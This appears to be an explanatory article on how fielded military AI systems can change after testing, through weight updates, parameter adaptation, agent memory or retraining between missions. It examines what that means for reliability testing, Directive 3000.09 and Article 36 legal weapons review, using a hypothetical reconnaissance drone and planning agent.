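# What Counts as a Military System Learning During Operations

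## Four ways a fielded military system can change

Armed forces now use a lot of software that engineers trained on examples rather than wrote rule by rule. It picks out vehicles in drone video, separates real threats from clutter on a radar, or drafts plans for a headquarters. Before such a system enters service, testers measure how well it performs, and some states also have lawyers examine whether its use would be lawful. Both groups make a frozen-model assumption, which is that the system in use behaves like the one they examined. But a system built on trained software can change after that point in four ways, and people who write about military AI disagree about which of them to call learning.

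### Training, weights and state

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. During training, a computer runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. Vasankari (2026), a former Finnish naval officer, describes the aim in the doctoral thesis *War Machine Learning* as approximating a function that maps inputs to outputs and also works on new data. Running the trained model on new input is called inference, and it does not by itself change the weights. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change once it is in the field.

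Parameters include the weights and every other adjustable number in the system, such as the gain of a flight controller or the score at which a detector raises an alarm. State is what a running system currently holds about its past inputs, such as the position and speed of a truck it is tracking. For a language model (a model trained to continue text), the most important state is the context, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation available to the model at a given moment. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a map or a database, that can take several steps towards a goal.

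All this fits in one line. Write the system's output as

*y* = *f*(*x*; *w*, *p*, *s*)

where *x* is the current input, *w* the weights, *p* the remaining parameters and *s* the state, context included. If the same *x* produces a different *y* on Tuesday than it did on Monday (chance variation aside), then *w*, *p* or *s* has changed. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, use a similar notation for language-model agents, with only two routes by which experience can alter later behaviour: the weights and the context.

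Engineers also distinguish offline learning, in which training ends before the system goes into use, from online learning, in which the system keeps training on data it receives during use.

### What Mitchell's definition leaves open

Many courses teach the definition of machine learning that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 1997. Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces the formal version, which requires naming an experience E, a class of tasks T and a measure of performance P. A program then learns from E if "its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with experience E".

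Mitchell does not specify where the improvement has to be stored. Suppose T is finding trucks in video, P is the share of trucks found, and E is yesterday's footage. A program that uses E to raise P meets the definition whether it changes its weights, changes one threshold, or keeps a file of notes about where trucks tend to park. Herbert Simon's older definition, from 1983, is no narrower. Maclin quotes him in *Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, as saying that learning denotes "changes in the system that are adaptive", so that it does the same task more effectively next time. The system could be the recognition software, the whole drone, or the drone together with its ground station and the technicians who maintain it.

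Maclin also gives Mitchell's short version, "improving automatically with experience", which includes the word "automatically" where the formal version does not. Whether a model that people retrain by hand has "learned" may therefore depend on which version is used. Both versions also require improvement, so a drone that adjusts itself until it mistakes ambulances for trucks has not learned in Mitchell's sense, even though a tester would want to know about that change.

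Extra computation on a single question and drift both fall outside the topic. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research field, uses persistence as the dividing line. A model that spends longer on one question may answer it better, but the system is usually unchanged afterwards. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists drift separately from adaptivity. It uses adaptivity for shifts in behaviour in response to new inputs, and drift for performance that degrades over time after deployment. A frozen model can drift when the enemy repaints his vehicles, because the model doesn't adjust to the change.

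### One drone and one planner

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone has a recogniser, an image model that scores each vehicle-like shape in the video between 0 and 1. The drone reports a truck when the score reaches 0.80. At the ground station, a language-model agent reads the reports and proposes where to search next, and an officer accepts or refuses each proposal. On Monday the enemy starts parking trucks under camouflage netting. A netted truck scores 0.70, so the drone doesn't report it.

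An online weight update is a change that a system makes to its own model's weights while it operates. Suppose the drone follows a truck down an open road and films it driving under a net. Because the drone never lost track of the vehicle, it saves the netted shape as a new training example labelled "truck". A training step then changes the weights, and on Tuesday the same netted truck scores 0.88 and the drone reports it. But the drone uses the same weights for its other judgements, so a netted farm trailer may now score 0.85 as a truck. And if the tracker had slipped from the truck to a shed, the drone would have trained itself on a shed labelled "truck". *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same hazard in language-model agents, where repeated updates can erase earlier knowledge or turn passing feedback and the agent's own errors into lasting behaviour.

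In on-board parameter adaptation, the system automatically adjusts a small, designated set of parameters during use, while the rest stay fixed. Suppose the designers let the drone lower its reporting threshold in haze, though never below 0.65. Haze comes in on Monday evening and the threshold drops to 0.68. The netted truck still scores 0.70, but the drone now reports it, and also mistakenly reports a fair number of bushes. If the designers have the drone keep the new threshold, it will start Tuesday reporting more doubtful shapes than it did on Monday morning. If they have it reset at power-up, it will behave exactly as it did then.

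Some changes don't fit neatly into either of these first two kinds. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a large model that otherwise stays fixed. Like the drone's threshold, an adapter is small and designated in advance. But it consists of weights, and unlike a threshold's value, these don't show an engineer what the model will now do.

In-context adaptation is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its current input, with the weights unchanged. On Monday the officer types that trucks are hiding under nets along the northern tree line, and for the rest of the session the planning agent puts tree lines at the top of its search plans. The effect ends with the session unless the agent has memory, meaning notes or records, whether correct or not, that it stores and reads back in later tasks. With a note saying that netted trucks reach the northern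 tree line after dark, the agent proposes on Tuesday to send the drone there at dusk, before anyone has mentioned the trucks that day.

This arrangement is common outside the military. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most language-model agents run with frozen weights because constant updates are costly and complex, so they can adapt only through changes to the prompt, context and memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) adds that each weight update would require new evaluation and safety checks. Agents can still improve substantially without weight updates. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a frozen model 109 tasks in four software and simulated environments and let it reread its earlier attempts, which raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Training an adapter as well raised the rate to 51.6%.

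In retraining between missions, people train a new version of the system on recent data, check it and load it before the next use. On Monday night technicians copy the drone's video, label the trucks under netting by hand, train a new recogniser and run it on the old test images to check that it can still distinguish tractors from tanks. They then load it on all twelve of the unit's drones. On Tuesday every drone can report trucks under netting, including drones that have never flown over one.

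| Kind of change | What changes | What sets it off | How long it lasts | Do all copies in a fleet change alike? | Can anyone examine the new version before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online weight update | The model's weights | The system, from its own inputs | Until a later update or a reset | No, unless the units pool their updates | Hardly: the system uses the new weights as soon as it has them |
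| On-board parameter adaptation | A few designated parameters, such as a threshold | The system, by a built-in rule | Minutes, or until power-off, or longer if the system saves the values | No, though all copies follow the same rule within the same limits | Not each new value, but testers can try out the permitted range in advance |
| In-context adaptation and agent memory | The context, and any stored notes | Users, incoming documents, or the agent's own note-taking | One session for context; until someone deletes them for notes | No, unless the copies share one store of notes | People can read the notes, if someone stops to do so; the resulting behaviour needs a test |
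| Retraining between missions | The model's weights, as a new version | People, after they collect data | Until the next version | Yes, if everyone loads the same version | Yes, for as long as the schedule allows |

The last column is less simple for agents than it looks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) contrasts memory held in weights, which is opaque to auditors, with external memory, which people can inspect and in principle reverse. This is an advantage of external memory, but an officer cannot tell from reading a note about tree lines what the agent will do with it when the next report contradicts it.

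Copies of a system can also share what they learn. *Learning on the Job* reports that one language model, Mistral Large, scored 0.224 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when given the notes that another, Claude Sonnet 5, had built up. Claude gained 0.066 from Mistral's notes. So what one agent learns can pass to a quite different agent as a text file. Copies can also share weights through federated learning, in which, as Vasankari explains, each unit trains on its own data and sends only its adjusted weights to a server, which averages them into one common model.

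### Two loose words

"During operations" can mean during a sortie or during a campaign. The sortie sense covers the time from take-off to landing, or from the start to the end of a single task. The campaign sense covers the weeks or months in which a unit keeps using the system against the same enemy. Monday night's retraining happened during operations only in the campaign sense.

"Learning" is an even looser term. Some people define it by mechanism, meaning whether the system's weights changed. Others define it by who made the change, the machine alone or people who could have refused it. Still others define it by effect, meaning whether the system now does something in battle that nobody examined. The planner with its notes fails the first test because its weights stayed the same, but it could easily pass the third. The retrained drones have new weights, but people made and checked them.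 When a threshold moves within its limits, the machine makes the change itself without altering any weights, and the change may have no effect that testers haven't already seen. The online weight update, made in flight, is the only one of the four that nearly everyone would call learning during operations.

Public descriptions often switch between these meanings. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) opens with the claim that the Aegis Combat System, which the company builds for US Navy warships, "learns from every mission". It later explains that crews send mission data to the company's AI centre ashore, where specialists process it and update the system's "weights" files in days or even hours. The ship's system has changed on the campaign reading but not on the sortie reading, because nothing in that procedure alters the weights while the ship is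 fighting. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* makes a bolder claim in its title. It describes a partnership between two companies that combine synthetic training images with federated learning for counter-drone models. Whether that amounts to online weight updates or to retraining between missions depends on whether somebody checks the averaged model before the drones or sensors use it.

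### Which kinds are in the field

Retraining between missions has the best public evidence, though much of it comes from sellers and sponsors. Besides Aegis, one example is the US Navy's work on underwater drones, where an exercise in the fall of 2023 cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DIU Contract Advances Rapid Edge AI Retraining for Counter Drone Systems* (2026) reports a contract to demonstrate retraining within hours on the field device after operators flag a problem. One contractor's chief executive explained that within three months a unit needs a different model from the one it started with. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability*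 also treats regular retraining on recent mission data as a requirement. Practice may be less consistent than these accounts suggest. Vasankari spent ten days in the Kyiv region in July 2025 and found that, among the firms he met, those building automatic tracking had tuned ready-made image models, but only a few said they fed field data back into their models. He calls his analysis of that point largely speculative.

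In-context adaptation is widespread in military offices and experimental in battle planning. The Department of War (the US defence department's current name) announced in *Launch of Agent Designer* a tool that lets all three million of its personnel build and share custom assistants for jobs like writing after-action reports. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026. The real system most like the invented planner is COA-GPT, a US Army research tool that drafts courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, put excerpts of doctrine into a language model's context, let a human correct the draft in plain words, and tested the plans in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II. Two years later, the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen,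 accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still called the tool experimental as it went into a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) similarly summarises the Pentagon's Agent Network, a project for battle-management agents, as "development and experimentation".

Radar receivers have long used the simplest form of on-board parameter adaptation, adjusting their own detection thresholds as the background noise changes. Public accounts of a fielded weapon whose trained recogniser retunes itself are much harder to find. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list many AI-enabled systems as deployed, from Russia's Lancet attack drone to the American Project Maven, but a system can be in use for years without its trained model changing.

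None of these companies or armed forces describes a fielded weapon that updates its weights online. Lockheed Martin's plan for Aegis comes closest. The company is building a kit of processors and software to move the data processing from shore to ship, so that Aegis could update itself in close to real time.

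## Why testing and legal review assume a system that stays the same

Before a weapon is used in battle, testers run a limited number of trials, count the failures, and estimate from the count how often it will fail in use. Military lawyers then rely on those estimates when they judge whether armed forces can lawfully use the weapon. Both groups' conclusions are sound only if the system that operates later, in a different place, is like the one they examined in the relevant ways.

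### What a run of clean trials supports

The simplest case is a test with no failures. Suppose testers fly the reconnaissance drone past 59 trucks parked in the open, and it reports every one. The drone may be excellent, but a mediocre one could also get this result by luck, so the testers calculate how likely that would be.

Let *R* be the reliability testers want to demonstrate, meaning the probability that the drone succeeds in a single trial. If the true probability is exactly *R* and no trial affects another, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. With *R* = 0.95 and *n* = 59, this is about 0.0485. A drone that misses one truck in twenty would therefore pass the test slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse drone would pass even less often. Testers therefore say that 59 trials without failure support 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

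For any other standard, they choose a confidence level *C* and look for the smallest *n* at which *R*ⁿ is no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the zero-failure formula:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence that a system is 95% reliable, testers need 59 trials without a failure. They need 299 for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. If a drone misses one truck, they need 93 trials in all to show 95% reliability with the same confidence.

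Here, 95% confidence means that a drone below the standard would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the drone is reliable. If a company keeps submitting slightly different versions until one passes, the figure no longer means much, because twenty versions that all fall just short will on average produce about one pass.

### What the formula takes for granted

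The formula requires that the trials involve the same system as later use, under representative conditions, and that they are independent of one another.

Solved for reliability, the formula shows that *n* clean trials support a reliability of (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*). Suppose the drone updates its own weights after trial 30. Only 29 of the 59 successes then belong to the version now flying, and 29 clean trials support a reliability of about 90%. If the drone updates itself again after the last trial, the current version has no trials at all, and the formula supports no reliability figure for it. The new version may well be better than the old one, but the 59 trials can't show that.

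Trials of a recogniser can still count as evidence after a small update if someone measures how often the old and new versions give different answers. The new version can fail only on vehicles where the old version failed or where the two disagree, so its failure rate can't exceed the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the old version fails on at most 5% of vehicles and the two disagree on 2%, the new one fails on at most 7%. But someone has to measure the disagreement on a fair sample of vehicles before the new version goes into use, and there is no time to do that when a drone updates itself in flight.

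A more radical reply is to test the drone together with its learning procedure. The formula requires only that every trial have the same chance of success, so the weights can change during a trial. Testers could start each trial with the factory weights, let the drone learn for a week against soldiers who play the enemy, and score it on one truck on the last day. Fifty-nine weeks without a failure would then support 95% reliability for a drone that has learned for a week. With a single drone, this would take more than a year of flying, and the result wouldn't cover a second week of learning or an enemy who behaves differently from the soldiers.

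Representative test conditions are just as hard to achieve. All 59 trucks stood in the open, so the test gave no information about trucks under netting. Including a few netted trucks would not be enough, because the overall failure rate is an average over the mix of weather, terrain and vehicles in the trials. That mix has to resemble the mix in use unless the testers reweight the results.

A lack of independence is harder to notice. If the testers filmed the 59 trucks on six flights, about ten per flight in the same light and against the same background, then success with one truck made success with the others on that flight more likely. In the worst case they have only six independent trials, which support a reliability of 61%. Fleets in use have the same problem. Twelve drones with identical weights will tend to make the same mistakes, so their twelve reports of a truck are weaker evidence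 than reports from twelve separate witnesses.

The system that has to stay the same includes the people who operate it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets without help. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. If a unit let the drones attack without asking the operator, any failure rate that testers had measured for drone and operator together would no longer apply, even if the software had not changed.

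### The American rules on testing

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. The reconnaissance drone and the planning agent would therefore fall outside it however much they changed, but adding a warhead to the drone would bring it under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this kind of gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

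For weapons that do fall under the directive, testers must check the hardware and software and then test the system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. After the initial operational test, the main realistic trial before full fielding, any further change must go through appropriate testing to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The 2012 version of the directive used the term "regression test" for this. The 2023 version drops the term but keeps the idea, and it calls for automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible.

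Testers must also look for new "operating states". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order separate additional tests for each new or revised state. A change to the "state transition matrix", which defines how the system can move between states, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

The term "machine learning" doesn't occur in the directive, although summaries sometimes use it as their example of a change that creates a new operating state. Whether a machine-learning update does so depends on how broadly one reads the glossary, which defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A model's weights are a very long vector, so on a broad reading every training step creates a new state, and a weapon that updates itself in flight would need new tests every few seconds. On a narrow reading, operating states are modes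 such as searching, tracking and attacking, so a weight update creates no new state, even though it may alter when the weapon goes from searching to attacking. The rule on "any further changes" covers most of the changes that the narrow reading leaves out, but it works only if someone knows that a change has happened and can keep the weapon out of use until the testers have finished.

The directive is meant to allow weapons to change. Testers have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system's autonomy algorithms on new input data. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, tests must also show, before fielding, that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. Three senior officials give that approval before formal development and again before fielding. They must also review any modified version that differs substantially from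 the one they approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but that waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

These rules may already be out of date. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the most recent update, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It isn't clear whether the department met the deadline, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

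A more recent order makes the assumption that a system stays the same into an administrative rule. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* says the memo tells the services not to repeat a weapon's safety review if its configuration and use are the same as before, unless a material change has introduced a new risk. This saves time with little added risk for a jammer with fixed settings, but when a recogniser adjusts itself, someone first has to notice that its configuration has changed.

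### Guidance for testers of AI

The directive leaves the methods to others. In February 2025 the Pentagon's office for developmental testing issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. Developmental tests are those that engineers and government teams run while a system is still being developed. The guidebook opens by acknowledging that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in input. A computer-vision model may also have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no straightforward meaning.

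Some of these problems affect even a frozen model. If a slight change of light can alter the model's answer, two scenes that look alike to a tester may not be alike for the model, so it becomes hard to tell which conditions a trial represents. The guidebook lists the rapid pace of configuration changes as an additional problem. It says that together these factors undermine testers' and decision makers' ability to generalise from particular tests. The zero-failure formula relies on the same inference, which the department's own testing office says is weaker for AI.

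The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing trials with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program has a certain property. It also treats testing as a continuum instead of a series of separate events, partly to allow "continuous validation" of fielded systems, including "learning systems". So the testing office expects some systems to keep changing after they enter service. Continuous validation is demanding, since each round needs fresh data, people to judge the results, and authority to withdraw a version that fails. The office plans to say more in later editions about generative AI, which includes language models, and about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a sequence of choices that leads to a goal.

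### What the lawyers examine

The legal duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. A state that develops its own weapon should therefore start the review early, while engineers can still change the design, and a state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review. On the usual reading, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal and expected use, not every conceivable misuse, so the review is a prediction, like the tester's estimate.

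The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but published counts of states known to review weapons systematically have usually been around twenty or fewer. The true number may be higher, because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or even disclose that they have a review procedure. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the treaty. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to ensure legal review of the acquisition, procurement or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding.

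A reviewer normally begins by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If none does, the reviewer asks whether the weapon by its nature causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The reviewer also asks whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires, since a weapon that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction is unlawful anywhere. States that have accepted the relevant rules also ask about widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

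A lawyer can answer few of these questions from legal texts alone. To judge a new bullet, the lawyer needs to know what it does to tissue, so technicians fire it into blocks of gelatine and see whether it breaks up. To judge a missile, the lawyer needs to know how far from the aiming point it lands. In both cases the lawyer relies on test results and assumes that later bullets or missiles will behave like the ones tested. That is a good assumption for ammunition from a well-run factory.

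A soldier with a rifle chooses whom to shoot, so the rules on choosing targets apply to the soldier at the moment of firing. These rules require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. If a weapon selects its own targets, part of that choice happens inside the weapon, and no soldier may be in a position to correct it. The reviewer then has to ask whether the weapon's way of selecting targets allows its user to obey the rules, including how often it mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle and what it does when a soldier surrenders. Some lawyers would leave such questions out of the weapons review and to the commander who decides to use the weapon, but the commander needs the same information and has much less time to get it.

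It isn't always clear whether the operator or the system selected the target. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a specific formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, the operator's original choice may no longer cover what they attack. The attack also depends far more on the swarm's recogniser than it did at launch, but a reviewer who treated the swarm as semi-autonomous would have paid the recogniser little attention.

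Reviewers can also approve a weapon with limits on its use, for example only at sea or only against radar transmitters. Like representative conditions in testing, these limits keep use within the range that the evidence covers. They don't help if the weapon's targeting behaviour changes within that range. Under the Hegseth memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally be completed within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. That gives a lawyer time to read a test report but hardly enough to commission a new one, so it is even more important that the report describes the version the troops will get.

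### Three things that "the same" can mean

People use the frozen-model assumption to mean that the model's file, its behaviour for a given input, or its error rate in the field stays the same.

The easiest thing to verify is that the software file is the same. A technician computes a short digital fingerprint of the software on the drone and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version, which takes seconds. But a match shows only that the fingerprinted file is unchanged. If the drone keeps its reporting threshold in a separate settings file, the recogniser's fingerprint will match on Tuesday even though the threshold dropped to 0.68 in Monday's haze. The planning agent's weights will also match, whatever it has written in its notes. Even if every file matches, the hardware may differ. A different processor may round numbers differently, so a vehicle that scored 0.8001 in the laboratory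 could score 0.7999 in the field, just below a threshold of 0.8.

A drone behaves the same for the same input if it makes the same reports when shown the same video. Technicians check this by replaying recorded video and comparing the reports. The behaviour can stay the same even if the file changes. For example, compressing the recogniser to fit a smaller chip may change every weight but leave the reports on all the recorded video the same. The check covers only recorded inputs, and an agent that keeps notes must start the replay with the notes it will carry into use.

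Commanders and lawyers ultimately care whether the error rate in the field stays the same, and it can change even when the file and the behaviour do not. Suppose the drone reports 95% of military trucks and wrongly reports 1% of other vehicles as military trucks. On a test range, half of the 10,000 vehicles it sees are military trucks. It correctly reports 4,750 of them and wrongly reports 50 other vehicles, so about 1% of its reports are wrong. Then the unit moves to a town where only 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military trucks. The drone correctly reports 95 and wrongly reports 99 others, so 51% of its reports are wrong. The error rate rose because more of the vehicles are civilian, even though the drone's weights and the vehicles' appearance stayed the same.

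The enemy's netting similarly raises the share of trucks the drone misses. Suppose the drone finds 95% of trucks in the open and none under nets. Once the enemy covers half of the trucks, the drone finds only 47.5% of them. Retraining on netted trucks might bring the figure back up. If so, the unit would have to change the model's file and behaviour to keep the error rate the testers promised. This is the best argument against a blanket rule that fielded models must never change.

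Still, an update can matter legally even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose the drone used to mistake ten sheds a week for trucks, and after an update it mistakes ten ambulances a week for trucks instead. A tester who counts only total errors would see no change, but the difference would matter to a lawyer who approved an armed version based on the earlier tests. Testers therefore have to break down the error rate by what the system gets wrong.

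Measuring any of this in the field is difficult because somebody has to find out what each vehicle really was. A patrol may later reach a wreck, but nobody compiles a list of the trucks that the drone overlooked. Directive 3000.09 nevertheless requires monitoring to identify when changes in the system or its surroundings call for more tests. Before fielding autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify that monitoring is in place to catch changes in the surroundings, the data inputs and the use. It is uncertain how well prepared American programmes are for this work. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, a small sample that included some at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that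 three of the 10 officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

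## The view that learning means a change to the trained weights

Some engineers and regulators decide what counts as learning by looking at the trained model, because a technician can find out in seconds whether a drone's weights have changed, while its error rate in the field is hard to measure. In the strictest form of this view, a system learns during operations only if its trained weights change then. If the weights are frozen, the system is an ordinary product with a version number. It did all its learning earlier, at the developer's, and testers and lawyers can examine the result.

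### The definitions behind the view

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines continuous learning as incremental training of an AI system "that takes place on an ongoing basis during the operation phase" of its life cycle. This only partly supports the view, since training normally changes the weights but the definition doesn't mention them. If the operation phase lasts until the system's retirement, the definition could also cover a unit that retrains its recogniser every Monday night. The standard covers retraining under a separate heading, so its drafters probably didn't mean to include this, but their wording doesn't rule it out.

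The vocabulary is still in its first edition. In July 2026, the Slovenian standards body adopted a version with corrections from December 2025 (SIST, *Information technology*, 2026). A draft amendment on generative AI has entries for prompt engineering and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's context (SIST, 2025). Both techniques can change a model's answers without training, so neither counts as continuous learning under the 2022 definition.

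The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, makes the distinction more clearly. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which is static in the operating environment, from learning AI, which is dynamic. The FAA avoids the usual terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection. A designer can check learned AI before anyone flies with it. With learning AI, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the designer has to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA considers that a research topic and suggests that it may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

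A designer may also collect data in service, train learned AI further and release an update. The FAA still counts this as learned AI, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often updates can be released. That fits the weights view well. But a footnote in the roadmap describes the same distinction as whether the algorithm is "under the direct control of the designer", which concerns who makes the change, not where the system stores it. The roadmap is Version I of a document that the FAA planned to update, so a later version may define the distinction differently.

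The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets limits even for models that don't change in flight. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, says that EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled examples, but not in the two most safety-critical classes of aircraft components. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that its framework deliberately sets boundaries, including "preventing adaptive or continuous learning".

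EASA is still preparing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses. In June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean allowing learning in flight, because a developer can do all of the training in a simulator and freeze the weights before the first flight.

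The definition closest to the weights view comes from medicine. According to Qualio's *ISO 14971 in the age of AI*, the 2026 technical specification ISO/TS 24971-2 uses "continuous learning" for a model that learns from patient data and modifies its own parameters over time. But the specification explicitly excludes devices built on large language models, the systems most likely to change their behaviour without changing their parameters.

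Neither aviation agency approves weapons, and a medical standard doesn't bind an army. Armed forces that adopt one of these definitions take it from regulators who don't have to plan for an enemy.

### The case for drawing the line at the weights

The main advantage of frozen weights is that everyone can know which model they are talking about. If one of the twelve drones running version 4.2 reports an ambulance as a truck, the unit can warn every other user of that version, and technicians can go back to version 4.1. If each drone had been updating its own weights, the warning might apply to only one of them.

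A fixed version also lets the unit pool its experience. If twelve identical drones each fly 100 hours, the unit has 1,200 hours of evidence about one model, though this is worth somewhat less in practice because the hours are not fully independent. If each drone updates itself, the unit has only 100 hours on each of twelve increasingly different models, and most of those hours were flown with weights that have since been replaced.

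Investigators benefit too. EASA wants AI-based systems to record data to monitor safety and support accident investigations. To replay a frozen recogniser's mistake, investigators need the recorded video, the settings and the version number. If the recogniser changes in flight, they also need the weights as they were at that moment. A model with 25 million weights of four bytes each takes up 100 megabytes. If it updates once a second during a two-hour flight, storing all 7,200 versions takes 720 gigabytes. The drone could instead record its starting weights and every training example, so that investigators could repeat the training. But small rounding differences between processors may grow over later updates, so the repeated training may not produce the same weights.

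This definition is also easy to apply in an inspection. An inspector can check whether the drone carries any software that trains the model, and engineers can store the weights in memory that the drone cannot overwrite. It takes much more judgement to decide whether an officer really approved a change, or whether a change matters legally.

Freezing a model's weights doesn't make it understandable, though. The FAA points out that designers normally trace each part of a system to a requirement but cannot do this for a neural network's weights. An inspector can therefore confirm that two drones carry the same file even if no one can explain why the model confuses trailers with trucks.

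### Weights, settings and state

Applying the view requires knowing which numbers are the weights, and that is harder than it sounds.

Many image models include normalisation steps, which keep internal signals on a familiar scale. The model multiplies an input *x* by a weight *a*, adds another weight *b*, subtracts an average μ and divides by a typical spread σ:

(*ax* + *b* − μ) / σ

Developers usually fix μ and σ at the end of training, but they can also let the drone recalculate them from recent video. Suppose *x* is a vehicle's contrast, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. In clear air μ is 50 and σ is 10, so a truck with a contrast of 60 gets a value of 1.0. In haze the truck's contrast falls to 35 and its value to −1.5. If the drone then recalculates μ as 30 and σ as 5, the truck's value returns to 1.0. But after an hour over a truck park, μ moves towards the trucks' own contrast, and a truck no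 longer stands out.

The drone hasn't touched *a* or *b*, so its maker could say that the weights are frozen. But the same formula can be written as

(*a*/σ)*x* + (*b* − μ)/σ

Engineers often merge the numbers in this way to make a model run faster. In the merged model, *a*/σ is a weight, so a drone that recalculates σ changes its weights. The two drones would produce the same outputs from the same video, apart from rounding, but on a literal reading of the view, only the one with the merged model has learned.

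The distinction between state and parameters is also unclear in trackers. A simple tracking filter corrects its estimate of a truck's position by a fraction of the error, called the gain. If the estimate is 100 metres along a road and the new measurement is 110, a gain of 0.2 moves the estimate to 102. Here the position is state and the gain is a parameter. But when engineers don't know a parameter well, such as a sensor's constant error, they often have the filter estimate it along with the position, which makes it part of the state. In the late 1980s, researchers trained entire neural networks this way, treating all the weights as the state of a filter.

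Adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier, should be an easier case. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and a typical adapter might add 65,536, or 0.4%. A company that trains only the adapter in the field can truthfully say that the base model is frozen. But training also sets the adapter's values, and engineers can add them into the main weights, so under this view a change to the adapter has to count as learning. If the developer instead trains one adapter for desert and one for snow, has both tested, and lets the drone choose between them, the drone is switching between finished models without training either one.

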